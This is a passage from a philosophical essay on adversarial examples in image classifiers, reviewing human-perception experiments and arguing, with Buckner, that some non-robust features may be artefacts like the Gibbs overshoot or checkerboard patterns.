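Most of us would probably judge whether a network has misperceived an image by what stood in front of the camera, but that standard requires a camera and a scene. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that adversarial examples are usually artificial, and that when they are, there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict. Buckner compares them to the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. People who argued about it wanted to know the dress's real colour, a question that makes sense for a photograph of an actual dress but has no clear answer for a drawing made to reproduce the effect. In Buckner's view, adversarial examples have no purpose except to make people and networks disagree, so we have little to appeal to when we doubt which of them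 is right.

The pictures that Reznik and colleagues used to compare robust classifiers with people came from an image generator, so they are not photographs of real lions or garbage trucks. People still agreed about them. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the classifiers used in making the pictures stayed at chance even when all ten viewers agreed. The design did not force every classifier down to chance, because in a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched them about 86% to 88% of the time. So the classifiers do disagree with people about these pictures, but calling the disagreement misperception also requires assuming that the pictures show whatever most people say they show.

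Buckner's point is weaker for the panda. The photograph was taken of a real panda, and changing each colour value by less than a hundredth of its range doesn't change what the photograph is of, just as brightening it slightly wouldn't. The same is true of the dog in the fixed-target dataset. Step 1 of the argument therefore seems sound for small changes to real photographs, but not for pictures that someone made from scratch.

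### Errors that are not misperceptions

If the altered picture does show a panda, "gibbon" is the wrong label. But a network can mislabel a picture in several ways, and only some of them are misperception.

If someone sees a coat on a chair in dim light as a crouching person, they misperceive it, because it looks like something it is not. An illusion is a systematic misperception that most viewers share and that usually persists when they know the truth. In a well-known example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after we measure them.

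Other errors leave perception intact. A person who mistakes a wax apple for a real one may see its colour, shape and shine exactly as they are, and go wrong only in concluding that it is fruit. Sometimes the response is correct and others misinterpret it. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast has detected smoke, and we are the ones who are wrong if we take the sound to mean that the house is on fire.

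The earlier example of 10,000 faint pixels resembles the smoke alarm. Under attack, a classifier that adds up the pixels still gets the sum right, but the sum now indicates the wrong class. The attacker has changed how the sum relates to the class, while the classifier responds to the sum as it did before. Deep networks also compute their features correctly from the altered pixels. To show that such a network misperceives, we would need a reason to think its internal state was about the animal and not just about a pattern in the pixels.

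Perhaps the error lies in judgement instead, as with the wax apple. This requires a boundary between perceiving and judging. We could count everything up to the last hidden layer as perception and the final weighted sum as judgement, but it is hard to say why the boundary should go there. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, observe that psychologists distinguish rapid recognition from slower, deliberate reasoning, and that the architecture of these networks doesn't divide easily in this way.

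Adversarial examples resemble illusions in that they are systematic and often transfer between networks. But illusions can persist even when people know better, and we can't ask whether adversarial examples do the same in an ordinary classifier, because it has no separate store of knowledge that could conflict with its output.

### Looking like a gibbon and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone prefer to compare the network's response to seeing a resemblance. A cloud can look like a dog, or a snakeskin shoe like a snake, without appearing to be one. People have separate concepts for resembling something and appearing to be that thing, but a standard classifier must choose a label from a fixed list and cannot express the difference. Its output "bagel" for a golden blob might therefore mean only that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list, which may well be true.

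This weakens step 2, because outputting "gibbon" may not amount to representing the picture as showing a gibbon. GoogLeNet's 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" doesn't settle the matter, because it measures only how far the score for "gibbon" is ahead of the other labels' scores, not how much the picture resembles a gibbon. If nearly all the confidence were split between "gibbon" and "panda", 99.3% would mean that the score for "gibbon" was about 5 higher, since ln(0.993/0.007) ≈ 5. Scores of 6 and 1 would give that result, and so would −20 and −25.

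The distinction helps more with strange patterns than with altered photographs. "Panda" was also among GoogLeNet's labels, and the altered picture looks far more like a panda than a gibbon to people. If resemblance means how alike things look to people, "gibbon" is still the wrong answer. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in this picture even if they had to choose between labels. They suggest that this may be because human eyes have limited sharpness and contrast sensitivity, not because of how people classify objects. If so, the network compares pictures partly by properties that people can't see, and whether the altered panda is "like" a gibbon depends on which properties count.

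### Viewers in a hurry

If people sometimes respond to adversarial perturbations as networks do, it is harder to treat the networks' responses as mistakes foreign to human perception. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks together, because examples that fool many networks are more likely to fool others. They also added a first layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of its gaze.

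A participant saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern, and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible on a screen but did not generally change people's answers when they had time to look.

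Participants made more errors on the altered photographs than on the originals. To check that this was not just due to lower image quality, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but destroys its effect on networks. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation the right way up, clearly for the pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants for each pair of classes. In that experiment, the error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

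Another test gave people no correct option. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of answers, people chose the answer the image had been altered towards more often than chance. Poor picture quality can't explain that, since it would not favour either answer.

These experiments are evidence of a small overlap between people and networks. Between 57% and 89% of the time, the same kinds of altered pictures fooled two networks that weren't used to make them. The authors ask whether the pictures fooled people or whether the alterations changed what the pictures showed. They conclude that the pictures fooled people, because viewers with unlimited time still gave the original label. Hurried viewers' answers are therefore judged against those of unhurried viewers. The authors acknowledge that an attack on unhurried viewers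 would need a better standard than human labels.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone gave people as much time as they liked. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. The others were static-like patterns, altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. The researchers recruited 200 people for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last.

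They mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data. The table gives both figures.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
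| Fooling image: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: choose from nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with an altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
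| Altered object from three angles: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ greatly on the tasks with 48 labels. Random guessing would produce one match in 48 trials on average, so a participant with two matches counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine by this method. But none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine's label on even half of the images.

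Agreement also varied widely between images. A few fooling images look like the thing in the label, such as one that the network labelled "chainlink fence". But when people chose from 48 labels, their agreement with the network was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people often guessed from a colour or a curve, which ruled out some labels but didn't identify the one the network chose.

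In a published review of Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone replied that the two measures suit different questions. The original study was meant to refute an earlier claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much. This seems right, and Dujmović and colleagues accept in the published critique that counting participants is a reasonable way to test for agreement above chance. But whether people and networks see the pictures alike depends on how much they agree, and the averages measure that better.

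Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own, which suggest that agreement depends heavily on the choice of labels and images.

- **Harder alternatives.** People saw ten fooling images with four labels each. When the wrong labels were random, they chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, this fell to 28.5%, against 25% for chance. One image was an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".
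- **Other images for the same labels.** For each label, the researchers used either the image that a separate group had judged most like the labelled object or the one it had judged least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both.
- **Other kinds of fooling image.** Agreement was about 26% for images made to fool ImageNet networks, where chance was 10%. For images made to fool digit classifiers it was close to chance, and for the static-like ones it was at chance.
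- **New static-like images.** The researchers made images that ImageNet networks labelled confidently, and asked people which of three best matched a label. They did no better than chance on any image.
- **Images that fool many networks.** They chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Agreement was above chance with random alternatives, but slightly below it with alternatives that suited the picture.

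If adversarial images transfer between networks because they have a resemblance that any good visual system would notice, people should agree with the networks more on images that transfer. Dujmović and colleagues found that they did not. They also doubt that weak human eyesight explains the gap between people and networks. The same method produced some images that people could match to labels and others that they couldn't, and some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

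Even when people matched the network's label, they may not have seen the picture as the network did. Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants truly recognised most of the objects or could have named them without a list. Choosing "bagel" for a golden blob is a judgement about what the blob looks like, and gives no reason to think that the person or the network took it to be a bagel.

### Slight shifts and large ones

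Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations small enough to pass for noise, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to choose the version altered towards "cat" when asked which looked more like a cat, and the other version when asked which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain this, because the pair was the same for both questions.

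The effect was tiny but reliable, even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps. People made the choice the perturbation predicted 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the pictures. People also made few errors when labelling a single altered picture, even with changes of up to 16 steps. The perturbations therefore slightly affected people's judgements of what a picture looked more like, but usually didn't change what they thought it showed.

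"Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception" suggests that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In a further experiment, people more often chose images perturbed using a network that compares distant parts of an image than images perturbed using one that starts from small neighbourhoods and combines them. The first network's perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. Some of what people respond to may therefore be ordinary visible structure.

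Perturbations made with robust networks have the largest effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. The changes had an overall length of up to 30, which is about 20 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. Random changes of that size don't change people's answers, and perturbations from an ordinary network had hardly any effect. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

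Judged by the original photograph's label, nine out of ten of these answers are mistakes. We could equally say that the changes turned a picture of a dog into a picture of something else, and that people reported it correctly. We can't choose between these descriptions by the size of the change, because a random change just as large does not alter what people see. The results also don't show that people share ordinary networks' weakness, because the perturbations that changed people's answers came from adversarially trained networks, which rely less on non-robust features.

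Nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system, so every perturbation in these experiments was made using a network and had to transfer to people. This makes it hard to compare people with a network attacked directly. Reznik and colleagues' classifiers, for example, agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time, not just half, on pictures made using other classifiers. Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using networks that had not been attacked directly either, and found that people typically needed about twice as large a perturbation for the same effect. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with time to look are fundamentally more robust, perhaps because of feedback connections in the brain, or have weaknesses that attacks made for networks don't exploit.

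## What an artefact is

We would have to know what a network's internal states are about before we could show that it misperceives a picture. Buckner's proposal avoids this requirement. A camera lens perceives nothing, but it can add a bright ring to a photograph, which a viewer may mistake for an object in the scene. If some of the patterns behind adversarial examples arise in a similar way, they could mislead us whether or not the network perceives anything. The proposal depends on what counts as an artefact, and the word has two quite different meanings.

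### Things people make on purpose

According to *Artifact* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. A wooden spoon is an artefact, but the shavings from carving it are not, because the carver didn't mean to make them. A stick that someone throws for a dog is not an artefact either, because nobody has modified it. Artefacts in this sense can also be abstract. The philosopher Terrone includes computer programs, and describes an artefact's function as the effect it should have when people use it according to plan.

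A trained network is an artefact in this sense. GoogLeNet's designers built it to label photographs, so it has a function and can fail to perform it. We can therefore criticise it for labelling a panda "gibbon" without supposing that it sees anything. It is less clear that it has malfunctioned. A tool doesn't malfunction when it fails at a task outside its intended use, as when a corkscrew fails to open a tin, and GoogLeNet's designers intended it for ordinary photographs.

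We also can't learn much about the patterns inside a network from the intended function of the whole. The designers chose the layers and the training images, but the training program set the weights, and nobody intended any particular feature that resulted. Some of these features may be by-products of training.

Buckner uses the word as experimenters do, for a misleading product of an instrument or method. Experimenters regard the mesosome as a classic example. Biochemists believed they had discovered this structure inside bacteria, but they had produced it themselves by the way they prepared their samples for the electron microscope (Feest, 2022, *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*). Nobody made mesosomes on purpose, so they are not artefacts in the sense that spoons are.

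### A deviant step between target and data

Buckner's journal article *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* defines artefacts as "systematic, reproducible patterns in transformed signals" that arise when our instruments interact with the world. A transformed signal is the output of processing, such as a photograph, a brain scan or the outputs of a network's hidden layer. Artefacts therefore differ from random noise and from patterns that belong to the thing under study. Buckner adds that they can carry predictive information, and that we easily misinterpret them until we understand their origins.

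Taken literally, this definition covers too much. Woodward (1989) points out that data always depend partly on the apparatus, and gives the example of a bubble chamber, which physicists use to detect particles. The chamber holds a liquid that is above its boiling point but has not yet boiled. When a charged particle passes through, the liquid boils along its path, and a camera records the bubbles. The photograph's appearance depends on the particle, but also on the liquid, the size of the chamber and the timing of the picture. A bubble track is thus a systematic, reproducible pattern that an instrument produces by interacting with the world, yet physicists treat it as good evidence of a particle. An artefact must therefore involve more than a contribution from the instrument.

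The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), try to say what an artefact is in their paper *Experimental Artefacts*. WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* traces their account to a dispute Dan-Cohen observed at a Princeton laboratory. Two synthetic biologists spent months trying to convince reviewers that their main finding was a result, not an artefact. They didn't know exactly how they had created something new, and part of their claim was that they didn't need to know. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition of an artefact in the philosophy of science and found that there wasn't one.

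Their own definition has a causal half and a pragmatic half. The causal half starts from the idea that an experiment sets up a chain of causes from a target to data, so that the data indicate something about the target. In their formal version, quoted by Colaço (2024) in *When remediating one artifact results in another*, an artefact is a systematic deviation in the data that comes from causes other than the target, and these causes "break or weaken the indicative correlation" between data and target. The bubble track is not an artefact by this definition, because the track still shows where the particle went, even though the liquid affects how it looks. The mesosome is an artefact, because the sample preparation produced a structure that the living bacteria did not contain.

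The pragmatic half concerns the choice of target. Craver and Dan-Cohen, quoted by Feest, judge evidence relative to "what one is trying to measure or otherwise accomplish". Their example is a sonogram, an image made with sound waves, in which kidney stones show up as sparkles. The sparkles are artefacts for someone studying the anatomy of the kidney, because nothing in the kidney sparkles. But a doctor looking for stones can use the same image, with the same causes, as evidence that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

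Feest instead defines artefacts as the conclusions of unsound inferences that researchers draw when they mistakenly think their data are reliable. By that definition, a sparkle on the screen is not an artefact until someone concludes something false from it. Colaço locates artefacts in the data and Buckner in the transformed signal, so for them a lens flare is still an artefact even when everyone recognises it. Their usage suits this debate better because we want to classify the patterns a network uses before anyone draws a conclusion from them. But Feest's account explains why a pattern's origin matters, since a researcher who knows the origin can avoid the false conclusion.

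### An overshoot that never goes away

One of Buckner's examples is simple enough to calculate. A square wave is a signal that stays at −1 for half of each cycle, jumps to +1, and stays there for the other half. Engineers and mathematicians often approximate a signal by a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, because sine waves are easy to work with. For a square wave that jumps upwards at *x* = 0 and repeats every 2π, the sum of the first *n* sine terms is:

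*S*ₙ(*x*) = (4/π) · [sin *x* + sin(3*x*)/3 + sin(5*x*)/5 + … + sin((2*n* − 1)*x*)/(2*n* − 1)]

Every term is smooth, so no finite sum of them can jump. The sum climbs steeply through zero, rises past +1, and then ripples above and below +1. This overshoot is the Gibbs phenomenon. To find the first peak, we need the slope of the sum, which simplifies to:

slope = (2/π) · sin(2*nx*) / sin *x*

To the right of the jump, the slope first reaches zero when 2*nx* = π, so the first peak is at *x* = π/(2*n*). The table shows what happens as we add terms. The correct value is 1 at every point in the table. Buckner illustrates the cases with 5 and 125 terms.

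| Number of sine terms | Position of the first peak | Height of the first peak | Value of the sum at *x* = 0.314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.314 | 1.182 | 1.182 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 1.179 | 1.041 |
| 125 | 0.013 | 1.179 | 1.008 |

The last column shows that the sum does improve at any fixed point. At *x* = 0.314, it is 18% too high with 5 terms and less than 1% too high with 125. But the peak has moved closer to the jump and is almost as high as before.

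At the peak, where *x* = π/(2*n*), the sum equals 2/π times an estimate of the area under the curve sin(*t*)/*t* between 0 and π, with the area cut into *n* strips. More terms make the strips narrower and the estimate better, so the height of the peak approaches 2/π times the exact area. Harvey Mudd College's *Fourier Series and Transforms* calculates this limit as about 1.179. The overshoot of 0.179 is about 9% of the jump, which is 2 units high. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gibbs’ Phenomenon* gives the same percentage for a wave that jumps from 0 to 1, where the peak is about 1.089.

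The peak is therefore excellent evidence of where the signal jumps, and it locates the jump more precisely with every added term. But it is poor evidence of the signal's height, because it is about 18% too high however many terms we use.

Someone who knows how the overshoot arises can use even the wrong height to work out the size of the jump. Next to an isolated jump, a long sum always overshoots by about 9% of the jump, so an overshoot of 0.179 means the jump is about 2 units high. Someone without that knowledge would naturally conclude that the signal briefly spikes.

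### A flare, a horn and a forest

Buckner observes that a lens flare carries information about the position and brightness of the lights in a scene, but that its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the lights. Flares seldom fool us because we know how cameras produce them. Researchers similarly understand how early image generators produced checkerboard patterns in their pictures.

Buckner also counts the Doppler effect as an artefact. Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres per second sounds a 400-hertz horn, and sound travels at 340 metres per second. A person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 hertz as it moves away. A naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed its note, but one who knows about the effect can calculate the train's speed from the two notes. Weather forecasters use the same principle.

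This example fits Buckner's definition less well than the others. The sound waves that reach the listener do have a higher frequency when the train is approaching, and any microphone beside the track would record it, so the shift is not added by the ear or the instrument. The shift is an artefact only if the target is the horn's note, in which case the train's motion is the interfering cause. If the target is the train's speed, the shift is the data used to measure it. Craver and Dan-Cohen's account handles both cases, because it allows the interfering cause to lie anywhere between the target and the data.

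The example closest to the debate about networks comes from Buckner's own experience. A visual migraine aura is a disturbance of vision that begins with a blind spot and spreads outwards as a jagged arc over 30 to 45 minutes. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickered between the trees, and the flicker reliably set off an aura. Buckner had no visual migraines anywhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day.

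If we treat "in the forest" as a label, the aura correlates strongly with it, which is what Ilyas and colleagues require of a useful feature. But the jagged arc is not part of the forest. A process in the visual cortex produced it, set off by the forest's spacing of trees and angle of light. A feature can therefore predict a label very well without resembling anything in the object. The correlation would disappear for a cyclist who doesn't get migraines, even though the flicker would still be there.

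### Noise, confounders, bugs and illusions

Random noise changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging reduces it. If each reading of a square wave had a random error of about 0.1, the average of 10,000 readings would have an error of about 0.001. The Gibbs overshoot would still be 0.179, because every reading goes through the same calculation. Colaço makes the general point that repeated sampling with the same arrangement cannot remove an artefact. Researchers have to change the arrangement or correct for its effects.

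Colaço also separates an artefact from the factor that produces it, and calls that factor a confounder. If someone moves during a brain scan, the movement is the confounder and the false pattern in the scan is the artefact. Craver and Dan-Cohen instead count artefacts as one kind of confound. Colaço's usage is more convenient here because we may see a pattern in a network's outputs long before we know what produced it.

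A bug belongs to one trained network, but it may still look reproducible because a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same picture every time. An artefact of deep learning should also reappear when someone trains another network by the same method on similar data, just as the overshoot appears whenever anyone uses a finite Fourier sum across a jump, and flares appear in any camera with a similar lens. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations did not meet this requirement.

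Illusions are harder to separate from artefacts, and Buckner lists perceptual illusions as examples of artefacts. This makes sense if an illusion is a pattern that the visual system produces when it processes a certain kind of scene. But an illusion also requires a viewer, while a computer can calculate a Gibbs overshoot with nobody watching. A photographer who mistakes a lens flare for an object in the room makes an error of judgement rather than perception, as does the person fooled by the wax apple. So even if all illusions are artefacts, we can call a pattern in a network an artefact without deciding whether the network perceives.

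### How much depends on the purpose

As with the sonogram, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and a result for another. Buckner gives a medical example involving the Gibbs phenomenon. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical signal, which we might process with a Fourier method. The overshoot may help us study the rhythm of the heartbeat, because it emphasises the parts of the signal that separate the phases of each beat. But it could cause a serious mistake if we need the signal's voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

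A real heartbeat has steep rises but no true jumps, so a long enough sum would follow it closely, though a shorter one still overshoots. Next to a sudden rise of 1 millivolt, the peak could be nearly 0.09 millivolts too high. That error wouldn't matter for timing, but it would matter for a voltage setting.

Buckner thinks the case shows that "artefact" is difficult to define. If an artefact is any pattern that arises from the interaction of a method with its input, the overshoot is an artefact in both uses, though it is harmful in only one. If an artefact has to be an undesirable error, the overshoot stops being an artefact as soon as somebody finds a use for it. The first definition seems preferable for studying networks, because under the second a pattern could change category when an engineer's plans changed, even if the network and its data stayed the same.

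One fan counted 721 lens flares in the director J.J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. Abrams explained that they were meant to suggest a future too bright for the frame to contain. Because he intended the flares, Buckner concludes that they are not artefacts. That seems too quick for the flares that came from real lights on the set. They arose just as unwanted ones do, and would still mislead a viewer who took one for the beam of a weapon. Abrams's intention instead changes how the audience uses the picture, since viewers do not watch the film to find out what was in the studio.

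Abrams reportedly also added some flares by computer. Those are artefacts only in the sense that a spoon is one, because someone made them for a purpose and they are not by-products of filming.

Colour raises a deeper problem because it depends on how our visual system processes light. The system estimates the lighting in a scene and corrects for it, so light of the same wavelength can look blue under one assumption about the lighting and gold under another. This is why people disagreed about the photograph of the dress. The philosopher John Locke held that the mind projects colour, unlike shape or number, onto experience, and Immanuel Kant extended the doubt to shape and number. If dependence on a processing system made something an artefact, we might have to conclude that everything we perceive is one, in which case the word would not help us judge a network.

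This is the same problem as the bubble chamber, and the causal account applies in the same way. Suppose we want to know the colour of a surface. White paper reflects different light at noon and under a yellowish lamp, but it looks white in both because the visual system corrects for the difference. This correction normally helps us judge the surface's colour more accurately, so ordinary colour vision is not an artefact for this purpose. In the photograph of the dress, the clues about lighting are ambiguous, and some viewers correct in the wrong direction. If we instead want to know which wavelengths reach the eye, the conclusion changes because the correction itself causes the error.

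Whether something is an artefact depends on the target people choose, so two researchers with different targets can both be right when one calls a pattern an artefact and the other doesn't. But once they have chosen, the answer no longer depends on what they want, just as whether a train is late depends on a timetable people wrote and not on what the passengers want. Whether the sparkles in a sonogram come from kidney tissue or from a stone, for example, is a fact about what caused them.

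In an example from brain imaging, researchers had good reason to want a pattern to be real. Colaço describes studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, to measure which areas of a resting person's brain were active together. The researchers reported that children have strong connections between nearby areas and weak ones between distant areas, and that this difference fades as they grow up. Other studies reported a similar pattern in people with neurodevelopmental disorders.

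Researchers then found that small head movements during a scan strengthen many of the measured short-range correlations and weaken many of the long-range ones. If younger children moved more in the scanner, they would show this pattern even with brains connected just like those of older children. When researchers accounted for head movement, the developmental pattern usually disappeared. One of them lamented that a favourite result of the previous five years was an artefact. Head movement was an interference because researchers had chosen to study brain development, but its effect on the scans did not depend on anyone's choice.

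The causal reply works only when someone has specified a target, and a classifier could have more than one. We therefore can't tell whether a feature is an artefact by looking at the feature alone. If the target is just the labels of ordinary photographs, a non-robust feature that helps predict them doesn't weaken the link between output and target, so it is not an artefact by Craver and Dan-Cohen's definition. If a biologist used the same network to learn how two species differ, the feature might well be an artefact.

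### Removing one artefact can create another

The brain-imaging researchers could try to deal with their artefact in several ways. Colaço distinguishes preventing an artefact, for example by restraining the person's head, from reducing it, as with shorter scans, and from correcting the data afterwards. Correction is often the most convenient option and sometimes the most ethical, since few people would want to restrain a child's head for a long scan.

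Researchers already corrected for head movement by shifting and rotating each image to match a reference image. This realigned the head, but it didn't undo the changes in brightness that movement causes by disrupting the scanner's magnetic fields. They therefore developed stronger corrections, including scrubbing, which automatically discards images when measures of movement or image quality pass a cutoff.

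The new corrections made breathing a problem. Breathing can look like head movement in the scanner's estimates even when it does not reduce the quality of the images. People also breathe more often than they move their heads, so the corrections changed the data a great deal and made them much less useful. Researchers had known about breathing for years and could control for it, and it produced a new artefact only when combined with the corrections for the old one.

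Colaço offers two possible explanations. The correction may have been too blunt, changing how breathing was treated as well as head movement. Or the two may be so closely connected in the scans that no correction could change one without changing the other. Either way, the researchers needed to know how the method removed head-movement artefacts, not just that it did. They could then have adjusted several corrections together, even if none of them affected only one thing. Some researchers later measured breathing with belts around the abdomen and wrote a program to model its effects, although the program often missed deep breaths.

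The Gibbs phenomenon shows the same trade-off. A standard remedy is to multiply the sine waves by factors that shrink as the frequency rises. In a long sum, this lowers the first peak from 1.18 to about 1.02, but it also makes the climb at the jump about 40% less steep. The remedy therefore helps an analyst measure the signal's height but makes it harder to tell how abruptly the signal changed.

Colaço expects such problems to recur as researchers use neural networks to clean their data. A network that learns only to remove the traces of head movement may do that well and still alter something its training didn't cover. Adversarial training deserves similar caution. It can change every weight in a network, so we can't assume that it removes the non-robust features and leaves everything else unchanged.

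## The argument that some non-robust features are artefacts

The debate about non-robust features began with the assumption that they were either noise that networks had overfitted or signal, meaning properties of the cats and dogs in the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found that the features help to label new photographs, which suggests that they are not noise. Buckner thinks it is too hasty to conclude that they are signal, because they could be artefacts, which are neither noise nor signal.

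Buckner doesn't number the steps of the argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Non-robust features help to predict the labels of new images, so they are not mere noise.
2. A pattern can predict a label without belonging to the thing in the picture.
3. Networks transform their input, and in doing so they can add systematic patterns of their own.
4. So some non-robust features may be artefacts.
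5. Artefacts mislead people who don't know their origin, but people who do know it can remove them or use them.
6. So it is costly to discard non-robust features, and risky to trust them before there is a theory of where they come from.

Step 4 is a modest claim. It doesn't mean that most non-robust features are artefacts, or that anyone has identified one that is. We could reasonably accept it today even if researchers later traced every such feature to real properties of the things pictured, such as fur or feathers. It also doesn't cover adversarial examples that exploit no predictive feature, such as the non-transferring ones that Nakkiran built.

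Step 6 needs an appreciable chance of artefacts, though. Almost any pattern in any data may be an artefact, so a bare possibility would hardly justify much caution. Buckner says it is possible, and perhaps even likely, that the last layers of a deep network sometimes produce predictive artefacts, but does not estimate how many features this affects. Whether such artefacts are likely depends mostly on step 3, and therefore on how networks process images.

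### Predicting without belonging

The best support for step 1 is the fixed-target experiment, in which a network trained on perturbed photographs with systematically wrong labels still classified unperturbed ones well.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of non-robust features only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images. Networks can also learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts. The paper argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone under other kinds of training too, and it concludes that adversarial examples are not real features.

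This objection narrows step 1 but does not refute it. Non-robust features would still help a network trained on labels to predict them, which noise could not do. If they helped only that kind of network, this might even favour Buckner, since an artefact depends on the method that produces it. But it might also mean that the features are real and faint, and that learning them helps a network only if it has labels to predict.

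For step 2, Buckner draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two descriptions lead us to expect different colours after the date, and we can't use past success at prediction to decide which to rely on.

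The puzzle supports only part of step 2. Predictions based on "grue" will presumably fail one day, whereas an artefact can remain predictive for as long as the method and the conditions stay the same. Buckner's migraine aura would have been just as good a sign of the German forest the following summer. That case supports step 2 more directly, because the prediction was perfect even though the jagged arc was not part of the forest.

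### How a generator draws a checkerboard

Many neural networks that generate images start with a small, coarse picture and enlarge it in stages. Early ones often left a faint checkerboard pattern on the result. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the pattern to the enlarging step, called deconvolution or transposed convolution. This step multiplies each value in the small picture by a set of weights, called the kernel, and adds the results to a patch of the larger picture. The patch shifts by a fixed number of pixels from one value to the next.

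A single row of pixels is enough to show the problem. Suppose the small row has three values, *a*, *b* and *c*. The kernel has three weights, *x*, *y* and *z*, and it moves two pixels for each new value. (Lecture slides by Batra give the same calculation for two values.)

| Pixel in the larger row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | *ax* | *ay* | *az* + *bx* | *by* | *bz* + *cx* | *cy* | *cz* |
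| Result if all values and weights are 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The small row in the last line is even, so its enlarged copy should be too, but the pixels away from the ends alternate between 2 and 1. This happens because each patch is three pixels wide but starts two pixels after the one before, so neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel. In a full picture, patches overlap along both rows and columns, and the two patterns multiply, so some pixels receive one contribution, some two and some four.

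Training could in principle remove the alternating pattern by making *x* + *z* = *y*, as with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. But this condition restricts what else the kernel can do, and a real layer has to balance many kernels. Odena and colleagues report that it is hard for networks to avoid the pattern completely. A kernel of four weights moving in steps of two can also produce it, even though every pixel away from the ends receives two contributions. The first and third weights add up on one pixel and the second and fourth on the next, and the two sums can differ. Trained networks of this kind also produced checkerboards, though milder ones.

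Several results suggest that the enlarging step causes the checkerboards. They disappeared when the researchers enlarged the picture by copying the nearest value and then applied an ordinary convolutional layer. Using deconvolution in only the last layer produced a pattern that repeated every two pixels, and using it in the last two layers added one that repeated every four. The checkerboards also appeared in untrained generators with random weights, so they could not have been learned from training photographs.

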